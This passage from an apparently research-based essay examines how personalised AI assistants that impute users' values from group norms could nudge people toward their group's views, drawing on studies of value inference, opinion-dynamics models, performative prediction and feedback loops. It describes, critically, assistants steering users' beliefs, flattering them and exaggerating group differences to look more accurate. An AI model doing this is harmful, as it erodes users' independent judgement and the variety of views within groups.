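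Frese and colleagues conclude that the applications help people make better-informed choices. This may be true overall, but the evidence at the threshold also suggests that some users treat "your best match" as a fact about themselves, even when it rests on a single answer. Two parties that differ by one point of agreement are nearly equally good matches, so the extra votes at the threshold come mostly from the ranking itself.

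An effect of 2 to 6 points is small compared with the shifts in Lund, but it is probably a better guide to how honest labels affect people in ordinary life. These users were deciding how to vote in a real election, and they had weeks of campaign news and conversations to weigh against the advice.

Ellen's assistant fills in part of her profile from what similar people think, but voting advice applications count only what users say. If Ellen answered a question about executions in one of them, her opposition would count in favour of parties that agreed with her. A user matched to a party would become a typical supporter only by also adopting its positions on issues that the questionnaire left out, which Frese and colleagues did not measure.

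### When people see what an AI has inferred

Some users accept an AI's description of them, some reject it and some settle in between. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), participants compared their self-ratings with ratings an AI had inferred from records of their behaviour at work. In 99 of 411 comparisons (24%), they looked for a middle ground. One participant, who had said they did not often make other people laugh, thanked the AI after seeing its evidence that they did. Another decided to "bump myself up" for explaining things clearly.

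These may have been real improvements in self-knowledge, since the AI had evidence that the participants had overlooked. An imputed value comes with no such evidence about the person. If the user the system placed at 1.11 instead of 2 moved her own estimate halfway towards the system's, she would describe herself as 1.56 standard deviations from her group's norm. The group average would have changed how she sees herself, although she had learned nothing new about her own behaviour.

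*AI and My Values*, the study in which an AI inferred people's values from casual chats, also recorded how its 20 participants reacted to the results. On the questionnaire's six-point scale, 63.6% of the AI's ratings were within one point of the participant's own. In a blind comparison of two charts, 15 participants thought the one based on their own survey answers represented them better, and five preferred the AI's. Some of those five had misread survey questions. One blamed her habit of choosing middle answers, which she considered common among Koreans.

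Participants often dismissed inferences that were based on poor evidence. One man had rated being wealthy as important, but the AI rated it lower, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. He laughed and called the reasoning "super forced." The AI gave one woman the highest possible score for wanting to avoid shame, and she replied that she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

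Another participant came to agree with the AI. He had scored 5 out of 6 for wanting his country to be secure and stable, but the AI gave him 2 because he had never talked about it. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." He seems to have accepted that not mentioning a value meant not holding it. The AI wrote its explanations in the first person, so he was reading reasons for a view that was not his as though he were giving them himself. The researchers warn that a fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a position they don't hold.

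In this study, the AI tended to overstate how much people valued independence and understate how much they valued tradition, whoever they were. A participant who accepted the AI's view of them would have moved toward the model's default picture of a person rather than the norm of their own group. For a conservative like Ellen, that could mean becoming less typical of her group.

People also resist when an AI changes how they describe themselves. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI rewrote participants' accounts of their situations in a more constructive way. Their ratings of how well the text matched their current selves fell by an average of 1.29 points on a five-point scale, and some edited the new version to tone down language that was too assertive or cheerful. Participants in the Google DeepMind trial were less willing at first to take advice from a personalised chatbot, which may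 be a milder form of the same reaction. Hacking's tenth engine is this kind of resistance, though he was thinking of groups, such as gay people who took back control of how doctors and the law classified them. Users can organise more easily against a named diagnosis than against a guess they haven't seen.

Longer use might weaken this resistance. In interviews for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), users of AI companions described gradual changes in how they saw themselves. One had become more confident but couldn't tell whether this came from working through problems or from the praise AI gives so freely. Another said putting views into words for the companion had sharpened them. This user may have become more distinctive rather than more typical, but people's own accounts can't show whether this happened, because someone who had moved toward a view an assistant attributed to her might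 also say she had finally understood what she thought.

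## What happens to the variety of values when many users are nudged toward their groups?

If Ellen adopts the Republican norm on executions, the country has one fewer conservative who opposes the death penalty. If assistants nudge millions of people this way, each group becomes more uniform. Nobody has measured this among real users. The available evidence comes from arithmetic, simulations and mathematical models, most of which assume that answers influence people and calculate the effects.

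The total variance of a population's views equals the average variance within its groups plus the variance of the group averages. For example, two groups of equal size might average −0.5 and +0.5 on the earlier scale from lenient to severe, each with a within-group variance of 1. Both averages are 0.5 from the overall average of 0, so the between-group variance is 0.5², or 0.25. The total variance is 1.25, and 20% of it is between the groups.

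Suppose every user has a fixed profile built from five answers and eventually adopts the position in it. As calculated earlier, these profiles have 0.56 times the variance of the people they describe. Variance within groups therefore falls to 0.56 and total variance to 0.81, which raises the between-group share of the total to 31%. The group averages stay at −0.5 and +0.5 because shrinkage pulls members toward their group's average from both sides, so a pollster who compared only averages would find no change.

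The loss of variety is much larger on a question that users were never asked. In the earlier example, the imputed views on such a question had a variance of 0.14. If users adopted those views, 64% of the remaining variance would lie between the groups. Assuming views within each group follow a bell curve, the share of each group's members on the other group's side of zero would fall from 31% to 9%.

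Most real divisions account for far less than 20% of the differences in people's answers. *The Cultural Divide* (Desmet and Wacziarg, 2018) grouped Americans in 11 ways, including by party, religion, income and gender, and compared their answers to 76 survey questions. It measured how often two random people answer differently, and how much less often two people from the same group do. For a yes-or-no question, this method gives the same between-group share as splitting the variance. Typically, 1–3% of the differences lay between groups. Party accounted for 1.4% on average from 1972 to 2016, though its share was rising, according to the researchers' summary for ProMarket. Even between countries, research cited in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* found shares of 10–20%.

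The death penalty divides people more than the average question does. In the Pew survey, 84% of Republicans and 38% of liberal Democrats favoured it. If those two groups were the same size, 22% of the variance in their answers would be between the groups, so the example is about right for Ellen's and Marcus's groups.

### When people move only part of the way

Few users would adopt their group's whole profile. If everyone moves a fraction m of the way toward it, the within-group variance falls by 1 − (1 − m)² of the full loss, meaning the loss if everyone adopted the whole profile. Early steps reduce variance the most because it depends on squared distances. Moving 10% of the way produces 19% of the full loss, and moving 30% produces 51%.

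| How far users move toward the profile | Within-group variance, question asked | Between-group share | Within-group variance, question not asked | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.92 | 21% | 0.84 | 23% |
| 30% | 0.77 | 24% | 0.56 | 31% |
| 100% | 0.56 | 31% | 0.14 | 64% |

The shift of 0.034 standard deviations in the eight-week experiment with hidden arguments gives a rough idea of scale. On the unasked question in the example, members' real views differ from their imputed ones by about 0.74 standard deviations on average. A shift of that size would move members about 5% of the way to their imputed views and remove about 8% of the variance within the group.

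People's attachment to their original views also limits how far they move. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of how opinions spread, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions of the people around them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI that edits what people write to each other, and shows that in the simplest version the AI has the same effect as an extra person who influences everyone and never changes position.

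Suppose we replace that neighbour with Ellen's profile. Each week, her original view makes up 19% of her new one, matching the rate of fading in the earlier example. The rest is nine parts last week's view and one part the profile's view. She moves 8% of the way towards the profile's view in the first week and eventually settles 30% of the way there, however long she keeps using the assistant. If she had no attachment to her original view, the same weekly nudge would eventually move her all the way.

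If everyone settled at 30%, each group would still lose 44% of its variance on the unasked question.

### If the system exaggerates the groups

So far the system has used the true group averages. Suppose instead that it places them at −0.75 and +0.75. If users move 30% of the way toward their imputed views on the unasked question, the real averages shift to about −0.58 and +0.58, and the between-group share reaches 37% instead of 31%. If users moved all the way, it would reach 80%. A pollster would notice this change but might attribute it to partisan media.

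Social influence can make the error worse. A group's members might listen only to each other, give their original views a weight of 20%, and use an AI that pulls every message 10% of the way toward its estimate of the group's position. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, that group's average would move 8% of the way toward the estimate in the first round and settle at 29%, because people keep responding to views the AI has already shifted. Their simulations on real social networks also showed small biases growing as people influenced each other. The AI in those simulations pulled everyone toward one position, so they are evidence that social influence amplifies bias, but not that separate groups would drift toward separate positions.

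Chen and colleagues also found a large gap between people and models in attitudes to gender roles. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' answers, but 60–69% in the models'. Exaggeration may not account for all of this gap. With the shrinkage in the invented example, correct guesses about an unasked question would raise the share from 10% to 44% even without exaggeration.

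### 50,000 simulated discussions

The closest thing to a test of many users at once is a simulation in which language models played the people. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026; Johannes Schneider, not the Susan Schneider who wrote about "intellectual leveling") simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, including one on whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Each simulated person rated the statement from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and gave a short reason. Over seven rounds, the simulated people read one another's views and, in most conditions, an AI assistant's, but remembered only the last four exchanges.

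The researchers told the assistant to agree with the user, disagree, or stay neutral. They also gave it a description of the user, the user's own answer, or neither. They then measured how far the average final rating differed from the average in discussions without an assistant.

In groups with varied members, an assistant that disagreed with users shifted the average by 0.123 points when it knew nothing about them and by 0.211 when it had a description of them. Knowing the user's actual answer did not increase the shift, which was 0.098. A description also significantly increased the effect of an assistant that agreed, but made no significant difference to a neutral one. In this simulation, describing the user strengthened a slant that the researchers had already chosen for the assistant.

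The assistant that agreed and had only a description is the most similar to Ellen's, because it had to work out what such a person would think and then support that view. However, Grisold and Schneider don't report whether groups became more uniform, and their measure would miss the main effect in the worked example. In that example, each group loses 44% of its variance but its average doesn't change, so the measured shift would be close to zero.

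The measure also captures only the size of a shift, not its direction. A neutral assistant had more effect in groups of similar people than in varied groups (0.123 against 0.069). Grisold and Schneider suggest that it pulled echo chambers back toward the middle, which is plausible, but they acknowledge that their results don't show whether the shift was toward moderation or extremity.

Language models are poor stand-ins for people in research on variety. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten simulated people discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. The standard deviation of their opinions started at 0.47 and ended between 0.08 and 0.36, depending on which of six models played them. When the researchers only surveyed the simulated people repeatedly, without any discussion, the standard deviation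 rose to 0.60 with GPT-4.1 and fell to 0.14 with Claude Opus 5. A loss of variety in a simulation may therefore come from the model used. Grisold and Schneider used three models, which helps, but the models' results agreed only moderately on which statements would show large shifts (correlations of 0.30 to 0.38).

Simulated people also start out too similar to one another. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, built 1,271 simulated residents of the Baltimore area from real residents' answers to 258 questions. They registered predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them. The simulation ranked the questions fairly well by average answer (correlation 0.71), but its answers had a variance of 0.06, while real people's had a variance of 0.10. It also did not reliably predict which questions would produce the most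 varied answers.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) trace this lack of variety to training that rewards the most likely text. They add that outsiders often write the text that names a group, so a model may learn how others see the group rather than how its members see themselves. They tested models from 2023, but GPT-4.1 still produced too little variety in Baltimore. The lack of variety matters here because a simulated conservative who supports executions from the start can't drift toward supporting them. A simulation with too few people like Ellen could therefore understate the loss of variety. It could also overstate the loss if its simulated people are too easily persuaded.

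Real people can also make groups more uniform by switching groups rather than changing their minds. In an experiment reported in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people held AI-assisted discussions and could switch groups between rounds. They changed their stance in only 6.4% of cases, and variety within groups changed mainly because people moved. If Ellen left the Republican Party because she was tired of being treated as a supporter of executions, Republicans would become more alike on the question even though her view hadn't changed. Surveys that compare parties over time can't separate such sorting from persuasion unless they follow the same people.

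### Many equilibria instead of one

In a mathematical model of writing style, personalisation can prevent everyone from becoming alike. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) represents each writer's style by how often they use various words and constructions. Each writer has a preferred style but conforms to the AI's style with strength λ between 0 and 1.

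If all authors use one AI with a fixed style, every author settles at

(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × the AI's style.

The AI's part is the same for everyone, so the difference between any two authors shrinks to 1 − λ of what it would have been. With λ = 0.5, it is half as large.

In the personalised version, each author has a separate AI that learns partly from that author's writing and partly from everyone's. If ρ is the share of learning that comes from the author's own writing, differences between authors shrink to (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) of their original size. With λ = 0.5, authors keep half their differences when ρ = 0, two-thirds when ρ = 0.5 and all of them when ρ = 1. Each author and AI settle at their own equilibrium instead of a common one. In simulations with 100 authors, raising ρ from 0 to 1 tripled the final diversity, from 0.057 to 0.171 on the researchers' measure.

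The algebra would work equally well for positions on the death penalty. We can represent imputed values by replacing the average of all authors with the average of the user's group. Group averages then don't change, while differences within each group shrink by the same factor as before. With λ and ρ both at 0.5, the within-group variance in the worked example falls from 1 to 0.44, and the between-group share of total variance rises to 36%. Members of each group end up clustered tightly around its norm, rather than each distinctive person having a separate equilibrium.

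A high ρ carries over less well from style to values. Writers reveal their style in every sentence, so an AI can learn it from a few emails. But Ellen might use an assistant for years without mentioning executions, and on that question ρ would be close to zero. Personalisation protects variety only where the system has evidence about the individual, and it lacks that evidence when it imputes a value. Thejaswi and colleagues also don't extend their claims about style to opinions or reasoning.

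An experiment on tastes illustrates the same limit. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had 348 people choose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, then had AI agents choose for them. An agent with no information about the person picked items that were far more popular than people's own choices. An agent with a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history picked items that were less popular than the person's own choices, so personalisation did prevent everyone from getting the same hits.

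But the personalised agent's choices for any one person were more alike than that person's own choices. People with unusual tastes were also generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices, unless the agent had seen their own choices in the same category. This is evidence about tailoring, not influence, because the agents made the choices and nobody's taste had to change. If values work similarly, an assistant might keep Ellen distinct from Marcus while removing the combination of views that makes her unusual among conservatives.

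Thejaswi and colleagues also model how much authors would choose to conform. In their model, conforming makes writing easier to read but less authentic, and authors benefit from being different from each other. An author who moves toward the common style also makes the others less distinctive, but has no reason to take that into account. Authors therefore conform more than is best for them as a group. If the benefit of conforming has a weight of 3, and authenticity and distinctiveness each have a weight of 1, authors go two-thirds of the way to the common style, although halfway would be best for everyone.

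Ellen doesn't choose to conform in this deliberate way, but her dissent could still benefit other people. In the model, this benefit is an assumption rather than a result. If the weight on distinctiveness were zero, convergence would be harmless standardisation. So the case against making groups more uniform depends on what other people gain from members like her.

### Is it enough for groups to differ?

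People who favour tailoring can point out that giving everyone answers with the same slant would reduce variety more. If all users in the worked example moved 30% of the way toward one position, the total variance would fall from 1.25 to 0.61. If they instead moved 30% of the way toward their imputed views on the unasked question, it would fall to 0.81. Tailored answers would have to move people about half of the way toward their imputed views to reduce the variance as much as the common slant.

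A single default for all users is also unlikely to be neutral. In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that models lean toward the norms of well-off, English-speaking populations in the Global North. They also cite research suggesting that groups solve problems better when their members have different perspectives. A conservative might reasonably prefer an assistant that errs toward conservatism to one that errs toward the outlook of its training data.

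But tailoring answers to groups preserves little variety when most differences are within groups. On the average question in Desmet and Wacziarg's data, party accounts for 1.4% of the differences in people's answers. If an assistant knew only people's parties and everyone adopted their party's average, the other 98.6% would disappear, although the parties would remain just as far apart. The comparison with a common slant also leaves out a third option, giving everyone a balanced answer that doesn't push them toward any particular view.

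The classic defence of variety inside groups is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that an unpopular opinion may be true or partly true, and that people hold even a true opinion as a prejudice if nobody challenges it. He similarly argued that society needs experiments in living, because people learn which ways of life are worth living by trying them, and that it needs eccentrics, because their example weakens the hold of custom.

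Desmet and Wacziarg's model of cultural change shows how dissent can spread. People inherit values, conform to the majority in their group, and sometimes adopt new values that only a minority held at first. Americans, for example, generally opposed legalising marijuana before a majority came to support it. An assistant that bases its answers on the group norm adds to the pressure to conform while a new view is still rare.

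A small push could matter a great deal at that stage. Suppose each year, every 100 people who hold a new view persuade ten others, while six of the 100 give it up. The minority grows by 4% a year. If slanted answers lead another five to give it up each year, the minority shrinks by 1% a year, and a view that might have become the majority view slowly dies out.

One good reply to Mill is that minority views include cruel and foolish ones, which a pull toward the average also weakens. Another is that new moral ideas can survive in another group. Opposition to the death penalty, for example, is not at risk of disappearing while most liberal Democrats share it. Committed dissenters are also hard to move, and Sourati and colleagues note that even small, closed groups generate variety from their members' own experience.

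In Mill's favor, nobody can reliably tell in advance which dissenters are mistaken. An assistant also most easily moves the undecided, whom dissenters need to reach if their views are to spread. A dissenter's group matters too. Ellen can tell other conservatives that she opposes executions for the same reason she opposes abortion, and they may listen to her more readily than to a liberal.

Members like Ellen and Marcus also give opposing groups something in common. A campaign to abolish the death penalty in a conservative state needs some Republican votes. In the worked example, full adoption of imputed views cut the share of members on the other group's side from 31% to 9%. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, studied how the overlap between ethnicity and values relates to political outcomes, using data on values in 76 countries. Countries where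 values divided more along ethnic lines had more civil conflict and fewer public goods, according to ProMarket, even though such divides were small in most places. This is a correlation, and it concerns ethnic groups rather than parties, but it is a reason not to dismiss a rise in the between-group share just because it starts from 1.4%.

One could reply that united groups sometimes cooperate better, because a leader who speaks for the whole party can make a bargain and keep it. If agreement were all that mattered, a common slant would also create more common ground than variety inside groups would. In the example, moving everyone 30% of the way toward one position brings the group averages 30% closer together, while tailoring leaves the averages unchanged. Mill would object to both the common slant and tailoring, since each leaves fewer people who disagree with those around them.

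## What happens when the system learns from people it has already influenced?

An assistant with a fixed profile can move a user no further than that profile. In the earlier example, a user was two standard deviations from her group's norm, but after five answers her profile placed her, on average, 1.11 away. If she gradually adopts the view in that profile, she stops at 1.11. If the system keeps updating the profile from her newer answers, she has no such stopping point, because it shrinks each new estimate toward the group average too. By the time she reaches 1.11, the profile has moved to 0.62.

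Suppose each round gives the system five new answers, which replace the old ones, so that w stays at 0.56. When the user is at distance d from the norm, her profile is at wd on average, and the gap between them is (1 − w)d. If she closes a share a of that gap, her expected distance becomes

d × (1 − a(1 − w)).

With a = 0.05, her remaining distance shrinks by about 2.2% each round and halves in about 31 rounds. Nobody has measured the value of a for a real assistant. The 5% matches the earlier estimate for an unasked question, which was based on the eight-week experiment with hidden arguments. If each round took eight weeks, 31 rounds would take nearly five years.

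The loop in Tomašev and colleagues' model holds the user near her old views. Shrinkage makes the same loop lead to the group norm.

People also drift back toward their original views. Suppose that each round the user recovers a share b of the distance to her original view. Her distance from the norm then settles at b / (b + a(1 − w)) of its starting value, where the two pulls cancel. With a fixed profile, it settles at (b + aw) / (b + a) of its starting value.

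| Pull back to the original view (b) | Final distance, fixed profile | Final distance, refreshed profile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 31% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 69% |
| 0.19 | 91% | 90% |

The last row uses the weekly rate of fading from the earlier example. At that rate, refreshing the profile makes almost no difference. The loop matters most when people have no firm view to return to, as with a sentencing bill.

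The drift also depends on how the system treats old answers. If it kept them all and weighted them equally, a user with no pull back toward her original view would still be 91% as far from the norm after 31 rounds as she was at the start, instead of 50%. This is because more answers raise w, and the oldest ones record what she thought before the assistant influenced her. But such a system would be slow to adjust if Ellen changed her mind for reasons of her own. Relying on recent messages solves that problem but allows the feedback loop to continue.

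The loop speeds up if the system also re-estimates how much members of the group differ. Once everyone's distance from the norm has halved, the within-group variance is about 0.25 instead of 1. With this lower estimate, the system treats unusual answers as more likely to be noise, and w falls from 0.56 to 0.24. Its earlier profiles made people more alike, so it now shrinks each profile more strongly toward the norm.

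### Better scores without better understanding

After the 31 rounds, the profile looks much more accurate. Its expected squared error for this user has fallen from 1.04, when she was two standard deviations from the norm, to 0.44, now that she is one away. The system still asks five questions and interprets the answers the same way, so all of the improvement comes from the change in her.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give this problem a formal definition. Let θ stand for a model's settings, ℓ for the penalty on a wrong prediction, and D(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use. The *performative risk* of the model is its average penalty on the data it brings about:

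PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ).

In ordinary machine learning, the choice of model doesn't change the data. Here it does, so a good model can mean two things. A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data it brings about, no other model would do better. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model brings about.

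Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction, but the same reasoning applies to two parties and a sentencing bill. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats would support the bill if nobody predicted anything. Assistants then slant their answers to fit the predictions, and for every point a prediction is above or below 50%, actual support moves 0.3 points in the same direction. A model that predicts 60% for Republicans raises their support to 63%. The developer retrains it to predict 63%, which raises support to 63.9%, and the process settles at 64.3%. The model is then stable because its predictions match actual support, so retraining no longer changes them.

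The optimal model predicts 75% support among Republicans and 25% among Democrats, but actual support becomes 67.5% and 32.5%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.225 against 0.230), because people who divide more sharply by party are easier to predict. In the paper's notation, the stable model's prediction differs from 50% by μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model's by μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the original difference from 50% and ε is the strength of the response. So a developer who cared only about accuracy after release would have a reason to exaggerate the difference between the parties.

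Retraining settles in this example because each change in support is only 0.3 times as large as the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining also settles in general if people respond weakly enough to the model and the penalty is well behaved enough, and that it may never settle otherwise.

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) divides a model's performance into *learning* (predicting people well as they are) and *steering* (moving them to where they are easier to predict). For the user in the 31 rounds, steering accounts for the entire fall from 1.04 to 0.44. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data such a model produces never contradict it.

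An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model only predicted an outcome or helped cause it. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital model that predicts a patient is likely to die. Doctors then withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient dies, and the prediction is recorded as correct. Perdomo proves that predictions can match outcomes in every subgroup and still explain none of the variation between people. If a forecast of 50% made each person equally likely to choose either side, half of every subgroup would end up on each side, and the forecasts would look perfectly calibrated. Retraining doesn't reliably fix this. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk.

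### Why users settle for the default

Susan Schneider describes a slower loop, in which developers train the next AI on text that people wrote with the last one. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) model this loop in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, with users who know exactly what they want and how the AI works.

Each user has a preferred output, such as an article with a particular political leaning. Preferences follow a bell curve, and the AI has the curve but not any one user's position on it. The user gives the AI some information about her preference, and it returns a weighted average of what she said and the population's mean. This is the shrinkage formula again, except that the user now chooses w by deciding how carefully to explain herself. If preferences have a variance of 1, her effort is (λ/2) × ln(1/(1 − w)), where λ measures how hard it is to communicate with the AI.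 An exact description (w = 1) would take infinite effort. She picks the w that minimises the squared error of the output plus her effort.

The table applies their formulas with λ = 1.

| User's distance from the average | Chosen w | Expected squared error | Error plus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 1.12 |
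| 3 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 1.28 |

About 61% of users tell the AI nothing about their preference and accept the default. A user at 0.3 loses almost nothing by doing this. Users at about 0.85 get the output furthest from what they wanted, because the default misrepresents them but they aren't different enough to find explaining worthwhile. More unusual users get a better match, but the effort of explaining makes their total loss the highest. Beyond some distance, users do the work themselves.

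If this carries over to values, an assistant misrepresents mild dissenters more than firm ones. A conservative with some doubts about executions might send a letter supporting them because correcting the assistant's draft is a nuisance, while Ellen would rewrite it. But the model assumes she knows the default and can see how it differs from her view. If the assistant guesses her answer to a question she has never considered, she has no view of her own to compare with the guess.

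Castro and colleagues then use the outputs of each round as the AI's picture of the population in the next. In this part of the model, everyone has to use the AI. The picture narrows, so the same explanation from a user changes the output less. Users would have to explain more to get an output that matches their preferences as closely as before, and some find that explaining is no longer worth the effort.

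Whether all variety disappears depends on how unusual the most unusual users are. If everyone's preference lies within a distance B of the average, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. Even the most extreme user can't gain more than B² by explaining herself, and eventually any explanation precise enough to change the output takes more effort than that gain is worth. If there is no limit to how unusual people can be, outputs never become identical in finite time, although their variety may still shrink toward zero. Castro and colleagues think it does when preferences follow a bell curve, but they have not proved it. If very unusual people are common enough that the variance of preferences is infinite, the variance of outputs stays infinite too.

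Opinions on most policies probably resemble the first case because they have limits, such as complete opposition to executions. In the simulations, though, outputs gathered both at the average and in smaller clusters on either side of it. These smaller clusters attracted nearby users, which slowed the loss of variety.

Three things can stop the collapse in the model. One is a reduction in the effort users need to communicate their preferences. If that effort falls quickly enough, variety can recover completely. If it falls too slowly and preferences are bounded, the outputs become identical, and from then on the AI gives so much weight to its existing estimate of users' preferences that nothing a user tells it has any effect.

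Another protection is the freedom to work without the AI. When users with the most unusual tastes find it too frustrating and leave, the work they do without it puts variety back into the training data. The next AI serves them better, so they return and the cycle starts again. This cycle keeps variety from falling below a certain level, but the protection weakens if people lose the skill of working alone.

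Developers can also add text that people wrote without AI, but the effect depends heavily on whose text they add. In a simulation where preferences had a variance of 1, adding data from the most unusual 1% of people kept the variance of outputs at 0.57. Adding data from the most typical 50% kept it at only 0.05, because the AI was already producing that kind of output.

These results concern what people write, not what they think. People's tastes never change in the model, and Castro and colleagues say that the loss of variety could be worse if tastes did change.

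### If opinions change as well

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a system that learns from people it has already influenced. In each round, a model produces several candidates, users pick those closest to their taste, and the developer trains the next model on the picks. Users' taste then moves slightly toward the new model's average output. If the developer trains only on the picks, any kind of output with a large enough lead at the start eventually displaces all the others.

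One experiment tested this with an image generator and a simulated preference. When the preference initially favored airplanes, their share of the images rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When it initially favored cats, cats became dominant instead. But when 90% of each training set came from a fixed, varied collection of photographs, all ten kinds of image kept roughly equal shares, regardless of the initial preference.

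The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of changing tastes. Making the preference drift faster or slower did not prevent the takeover, so repeated selection was probably the main cause. The proof also does not cover the reassuring result. At the experiment's settings, it guarantees a single stable outcome only if users' picks make up less than one part in a billion of the training data, whereas the experiment used 10%.

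*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that people and AI can become trapped in a shared false belief because each counts the other's opinion as independent evidence. Suppose Ellen mentions a doubt, the AI learns from her message, and its next answer expresses the same doubt. She takes this as outside confirmation and becomes surer that her doubt is justified, and the AI then learns from her greater confidence.

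In one model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate some quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁ relative to its own evidence, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group becomes certain of a wrong answer, even though everyone keeps receiving accurate new evidence. With 100 people, this happens even if both weights are only slightly above 0.1. Otherwise, the group finds the truth.

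Qiu and colleagues suggest that personalising an AI merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but by their formula the small ones are much harder to get trapped in. With one user, N − 1 is 1, so the user could get trapped only if the user or the AI gave more weight to the other's opinion than to its own evidence. A system that imputes Ellen's values from the views of thousands of similar users falls somewhere between these cases, because its echo chamber is in effect the size of her group.

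Double counting seems to matter in simulations. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to give less weight to reports that only repeat what an AI already said. Drift and related errors fell by 65–77% in one family of models and by 79–91% in another, but the people were simulated with a formula.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. The copies consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own views. On all four topics, their opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. However, the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority, and as the previous section explained, simulated people often lose variety for other reasons.

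Their most interesting evidence comes from 837,989 real users' conversations on a site that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety on those subjects fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. At each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version, the trend turned downward. We would expect these downturns if each version had learned from users influenced by the previous one.

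We would also expect a loss of variety if people used the newer versions for a narrower range of tasks. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after a switch, but only two were statistically significant. The measures also track which subjects people raise, not their opinions on them, and two people who both mention the death penalty may disagree about it. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

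Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, ask whose opinions such an AI would amplify. In their model, people learn about a fact from each other and from an AI trained on everyone's current beliefs. People reach a consensus with or without the AI, but the AI can change how close it is to the truth. If people mostly listen to their own group, the majority's beliefs already carry too much weight, and an AI trained mainly on those beliefs gives them even more. Giving the minority more weight in training helps when groups are moderately separate but can make things worse when they are very separate. When the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting the groups reliably improves on having no AI.

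### Separate audiences, separate norms

In all of these retraining models, the whole population moves toward a single outcome. The models would describe Ellen's situation better if each group in them had its own AI. Castro and colleagues did not study this case, but if their result for bounded preferences were applied to each party separately, every party's output would end up at that party's average, and the only remaining variety would be between parties.

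*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, by Petter Törnberg and colleagues, studies how separate norms can develop through a loop they call the "centrifugal alignment spiral". In this loop, people choose an AI that suits their politics, each AI learns from its own audience, and the growing differences between the AIs attract even more one-sided audiences.

There is some evidence that people choose this way. In a related experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. In 71% of cases, people went back to a model they had preferred before.

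To test whether feedback pushes models apart, the researchers trained pairs of copies of the same model on simulated feedback. In each pair, one copy's audience was 90% Democratic and the other's was 90% Republican. The copies answered 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. Paired copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers on 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. The researchers didn't compare copies trained on the same audience, so some of these differences could be due to chance. But in all 15 pairs, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. Qwen's copies differed almost as much on subjects left out of the training.

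The simulation in effect assigned the group norm to every member, so its audiences contained nobody like Ellen or Marcus. Each simulated Republican preferred whichever available answer was most popular among real Republicans, so all of them would have rewarded support for the death penalty. Real audiences would send a more mixed signal, and the models would probably move apart more slowly. The 90/10 split was also deliberately extreme.

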